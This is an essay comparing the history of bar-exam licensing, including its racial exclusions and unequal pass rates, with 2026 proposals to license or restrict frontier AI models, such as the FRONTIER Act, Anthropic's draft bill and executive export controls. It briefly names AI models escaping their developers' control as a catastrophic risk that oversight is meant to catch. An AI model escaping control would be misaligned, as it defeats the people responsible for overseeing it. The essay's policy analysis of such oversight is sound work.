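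That argument doesn't depend on hostility to immigrants, although many of the people who made it were hostile to them. If a legislature can't tell good schools from bad ones, requiring everyone to take an exam is a simple way to check the bad schools' graduates before admitting them. But the argument should have weakened as states began to require a degree from an approved school, and states still kept adding the exam.

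The 1921 resolution worked slowly. Fifteen states still had diploma privilege in 1949. Ten of them had dropped it by 1970, in parts of the South because of race.

South Carolina opened a separate law school for Black students in 1947 to avoid integrating its existing one. It abolished diploma privilege just before the new school's first class graduated in 1950, almost certainly to keep Black graduates out of the profession. Markovic quotes a state senate leader as saying the exam would "bar Negroes and some undesirable whites."

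Florida also ended its diploma privilege after setting up a law school for Black students at Florida A&M University in 1949. The timing suggests a racial motive, but a general fear of competition may also have contributed. A 1951 article credited the privilege with a 42 percent rise in enrollment at Florida's law schools.

In Alabama, diploma privilege itself accounted for much of the exclusion. Graduates of the University of Alabama could practice without an exam, but the university refused to enroll Black students, and the state paid for them to study elsewhere. When they returned, they had to take the bar exam because they had graduated out of state. In 1950 Alabama's highest court held that they had no right to the privilege, even though the university would not have admitted them. Alabama abolished the privilege in 1961, when a second accredited law school moved there. Abolition at least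 put white and Black graduates under the same formal rule. Neither method of admission is inherently fair, since a faculty's power to admit its own graduates to practice excluded Black lawyers in Alabama, and an exam was meant to exclude them in South Carolina.

### Unequal pass rates

An exam can keep a group out even if nobody now intends it to. Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates have historically failed bar exams at higher rates than white candidates. The American Bar Association reported that 88 percent of white first-time candidates passed in 2020, compared with 80 percent of Asian, 76 percent of Hispanic and 66 percent of Black candidates. Black first-time candidates failed almost three times as often as white ones.

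Federal guidelines on employment tests use a rough rule for gaps of this kind. If one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, officials generally treat the test as having an adverse impact on that group:

66 ÷ 88 = 0.75

An employer whose test had a pass-rate ratio below 0.8 would usually have to show that the test was related to the job. Bar exams don't have to meet this requirement, and Markovic reports that some commentators argue they would fail it because their validity is unproved. Courts have rejected constitutional challenges to the exams, though some judges have worried about arbitrary grading and unscientific cut scores.

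The gap alone doesn't show that the questions are biased. Candidates differ in their earlier schooling, in their debts, and in whether they can afford to stop working for two months to study. An exam could measure legal knowledge accurately and still reproduce those differences. Researchers could learn more by comparing the later work of lawyers from different groups who had the same score. If Black lawyers with a score of 266 did better work than white lawyers with the same score, the exam would be underestimating Black candidates. If they did equally well, the score would predict the same quality of work for both groups, but the state would still have to decide whether such a weak predictor justified excluding so many people.

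That question matters most near the cut score. A state that raises its cut score by a few points will probably exclude a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates, and it would do so without evidence that clients benefit.

### The case for an outside exam

A law school that depends on tuition has a conflict of interest in licensing its own graduates, especially if applicants choose it because its degree comes with a license. In 2020, when the pandemic led states to consider admitting graduates without an exam, the National Conference of Bar Examiners warned that this would leave "no independent, vetted, objective, or consistent final check" on their competence.

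The National Conference sells exams, so it had an interest in the answer too. But its argument about schools is sound. A common exam also helps outsiders, because a graduate of an unknown school can use it to prove that she knows as much law as a graduate of Harvard. Without the exam, employers and courts might rely even more on a school's reputation, which would do little to help the students the evening schools served.

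The argument supports having some outside check, but it doesn't show that the check must be a two-day exam, that the National Conference should write it, or that practicing lawyers should control the cut score. Oregon's portfolio graders are also an outside check, since they don't know the candidate as the supervisor does.

A person can support a bar exam to protect clients, to keep fees high, or both, and the rule looks the same in each case. The two motives would lead gatekeepers to different decisions about details, such as whether to publish evidence that a lower cut score did no harm. AI legislation raises the same difficulty, with AI companies in the position of both the candidates and the established profession.

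### The FRONTIER Act: a license for the examiners

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess how well the largest AI developers control catastrophic risks. The bar exam equivalent would be a state that licensed the National Conference of Bar Examiners and could revoke its license.

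The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Larger developers have greater duties.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
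|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold S. 2938 also uses | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check that the company follows it |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

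The auditor who reviews a large developer each year needs experience but no license, and checks only whether the company followed its own rules, so a company with weak rules could pass. The licensed organization would have to judge whether the rules are adequate, which takes more expertise and leaves more room for favoritism.

To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. Commerce would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Regulations would require organizations to report where their money comes from and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

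Commerce would have to revoke the license if the plan was materially misleading, if the organization seriously departed from it or lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if it broke its other duties under the bill. Commerce would also have to revoke the license if models the organization had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organization showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

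This last ground holds the examiner responsible for what happens after the exam, which bar examiners have never been. The National Conference doesn't lose the exam when lawyers who passed it serve their clients badly. The rule could also lead evaluators to recommend more fixes than a model needs, since a recommendation takes little effort and may later save their license.

The bill's standard would be hard to apply, though. It counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas bar examiners at least have a numerical passing score to defend. Two honest evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much a possible new medicine is worth compared with a small chance of an attack.

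A very large developer would also choose its own evaluator. The bill forbids large developers to make their yearly auditor's fee depend on the result, but it leaves the fees of verification organizations to the regulations on conflicts of interest. It also makes licensed organizations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Perhaps nobody would take the work without some immunity, but it leaves the fear of losing a license as an evaluator's main reason to be careful, and that threat is weak unless Commerce is willing to revoke licenses.

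Commerce would also control when the system began, because developers would have to hire a verification organization within a year of the department licensing the first one with room for a client. If the department licensed none, developers would never have to hire one.

The size thresholds keep the most expensive duties away from small companies, which partly addresses the worry about incumbents. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended this targeted approach in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending figures to count as large. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on a very powerful model and sold nothing yet would not qualify, so sparing newcomers these duties can leave the public unprotected from their models. Commerce could raise the thresholds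 but not lower them.

The sponsors had different reasons for backing the bill. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about an earlier draft, says that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers involving outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. It could appeal both to companies that wanted a single set of rules and to voters worried about cyberattacks.

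The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action on it. Other AI bills have stalled after clearing committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Who may stop a release

A verification organization could not block a model. It would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months, and it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including the developer's internal use of it.

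The FRONTIER Act gives the developer several ways to fight such an order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have to show adequate evidence for the order and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. A federal court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final order was issued, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore keep a safe model off the market for six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence.

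Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would give that power to a judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block a model and prove its case there. No other agency could suspend one. The harm would have to be imminent, similar in scale to the harm specified in the House bill, and caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

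Outside evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a license. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

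Bullock's worry is the nineteenth-century bar's problem of the lenient judge. Suppose that four evaluators in five would reject a certain model, and that their judgments are independent. An evaluator chosen at random would approve it 20 percent of the time. A company that could quietly sound out five evaluators before hiring one would find at least one willing to approve the model about 67 percent of the time:

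1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

A license would remove some incompetent evaluators, but it would not stop a company from picking the most lenient of the rest. Both bills would let the company choose its evaluator.

The draft also fits poorly with Anthropic's earlier position. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they were funded. The company also wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

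Between June and October, the government had used its power to take Anthropic products off the market, so the company has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Hashim accepts that this explains the draft, but thinks the company is putting its own protection ahead of the public's. Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the court would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

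That omission would be easy to repair, but the disagreement over which mistake to risk is harder to resolve. Under the House bill, officials may sometimes suspend a safe model for weeks, while under Anthropic's draft a dangerous one may stay in use during a legal dispute. If the danger is a biological weapon, leaving the model in use is much worse, which favors letting officials act first and go to court soon afterward. If officials are likely to use the power against companies they dislike, more of their orders will suspend safe models.

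After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Hashim also says the draft's provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research are better than the House bill's.

### Federal control of releases in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, without waiting for either bill. The Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that companies would take part voluntarily. By its own terms, the order did not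 authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order called for, but did not publish it.

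The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group critical of the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name. Strictly, there was no license, because no published rule forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. It may have agreed out of caution, because it shared the government's concerns, or because it feared the same treatment. Outsiders can't tell which, and that is a good reason to want written rules.

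The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defends the order as a way to strengthen cyber defenses and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Mythos's hacking abilities gave a concrete example of the danger, and Congress had passed no law for the situation. Keeping the test secret also has an advantage, since a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and could end up in the next model's training data. GPT-5.6 was delayed only twelve days, from its limited release to its reported approval. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

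It objects mainly to the lack of limits. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a supply chain risk. If officials can restrict a model without publishing a standard or their reasons, neither the company nor the public can tell a security decision from a reprisal. Southern legislatures also gave respectable reasons for requiring a bar exam, and the true reason in South Carolina is clear mainly because a politician stated it openly.

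The FRONTIER Act would bar everyone in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except through the Act's own procedure. Officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, so the protection would depend partly on how closely courts examined that reason.

On September 29 Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will pick their auditors before the standards are settled. An auditor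 can begin useful work without a final standard, but this order also gives a company the chance to choose an auditor whose views it already likes.

### New York's chatbot bill

Both companies and human professionals can use their influence to shape AI licensing, the companies to weaken the requirements and the professionals to keep AI systems out. New York's Senate Bill S7263, introduced in 2025, has divided people along these lines. It would make a company liable if its chatbot gave a substantive answer that would count as unlicensed practice of law, medicine or several other professions if a person gave it. A company could not avoid liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine.

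The case for the bill starts with people like Graciela Dela Torre, who, if Nippon Life's allegations are true, trusted ChatGPT over her own lawyer. A disclaimer does little to protect someone who can't judge the advice. Liability also gives companies a reason to find and fix dangerous answers, regardless of which exams the model has passed.

Critics see the bill as protectionist. A tenant with no lawyer may lose the only help available. The bill gives companies no test they could pass to earn the right to give advice. Liability depends on whether the answer required a licensed person, not on whether it was good. A company that could be sued over any substantive answer might have its chatbot refuse to give any, which would benefit licensed professionals whether or not it benefited the public.

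Both sides describe real effects, and a change to the bill could help tell them apart. The legislature could exempt a chatbot from the rules on unlicensed practice for any task on which it had passed an independent test, as Bonardi and Branting propose for legal help, while keeping the company liable for careless mistakes. A professional body worried only about bad advice should be able to accept that exemption. If it still objected when tested chatbots made fewer mistakes than its members, it would more likely be objecting to the competition.

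### Keeping the gatekeeper honest

Nobody can reliably read a gatekeeper's motives, so the rules have to work even if the motives are bad.

A gatekeeper should publish its standard before it judges anyone. For dangerous capabilities, the test questions may have to stay secret, but the government can still say which abilities it tests for, what result leads to a restriction, and what a company can do to have the restriction lifted. The House bill requires an order suspending a model to state the conditions for ending the suspension. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether two companies with similar models got similar treatment. A standard also has to change as models change. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argues that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

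Developers could pay a fee into a common fund, and a public office could assign evaluators at random from the licensed pool, because a company should not directly pay an evaluator it chose. In the example above, this would lower the weak model's chance of approval from 67 percent back to 20 percent. The public office would need oversight, because an official who controls the fund could withhold work or payment from an evaluator who reached unwelcome conclusions. Fixing the fees and publishing the assignments afterward would make this harder.

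Bodies that represent incumbents also need limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that one developer's plan for governing frontier AI presents the leading companies as indispensable partners of the state. Regulators need those companies' knowledge, much as bar examiners need practicing lawyers to write good questions. But people who will gain or lose from a passing score should not have the deciding vote on it.

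Appeals usually protect only the party that failed. A developer can challenge an order that suspends its model, and a bar candidate can complain about a failing grade, but the people a mistaken pass would harm can't appeal because they don't yet know who they are. The House bill partly addresses this by letting Commerce demand a new assessment at any time. The law could also let a state attorney general or a group of outside researchers request one, and require Commerce to answer in writing if it refuses. To limit the number of requests, the law could require new evidence, such as a successful jailbreak or a serious incident.

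Critics also need data on what happened after each decision. The Nevada study of the bar exam was possible because the state bar gave researchers individual scores. The FRONTIER Act would have developers publish redacted assessment reports, which would help. But Commerce would report serious incidents to Congress only in anonymized totals, and the public could not obtain the full assessments through a freedom of information request. Outsiders could see, for example, that six serious incidents had occurred in a year, but not whether the same evaluator had cleared every model involved.

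When a model is involved in an incident, the Commerce Department could publish which organization had assessed it and what that organization had concluded, after a delay long enough to fix any security flaw. It would also need to publish how many models each organization had assessed, since an evaluator with six incidents among 60 models may be more careful than one with two among five. State bars should also publish pass rates by race and by school at each possible cut score, and an AI regulator should list the developers it turned away or delayed, with its reasons. Clients and users rarely complain when a gatekeeper excludes people unfairly, because they never encounter the lawyers and products it kept out.
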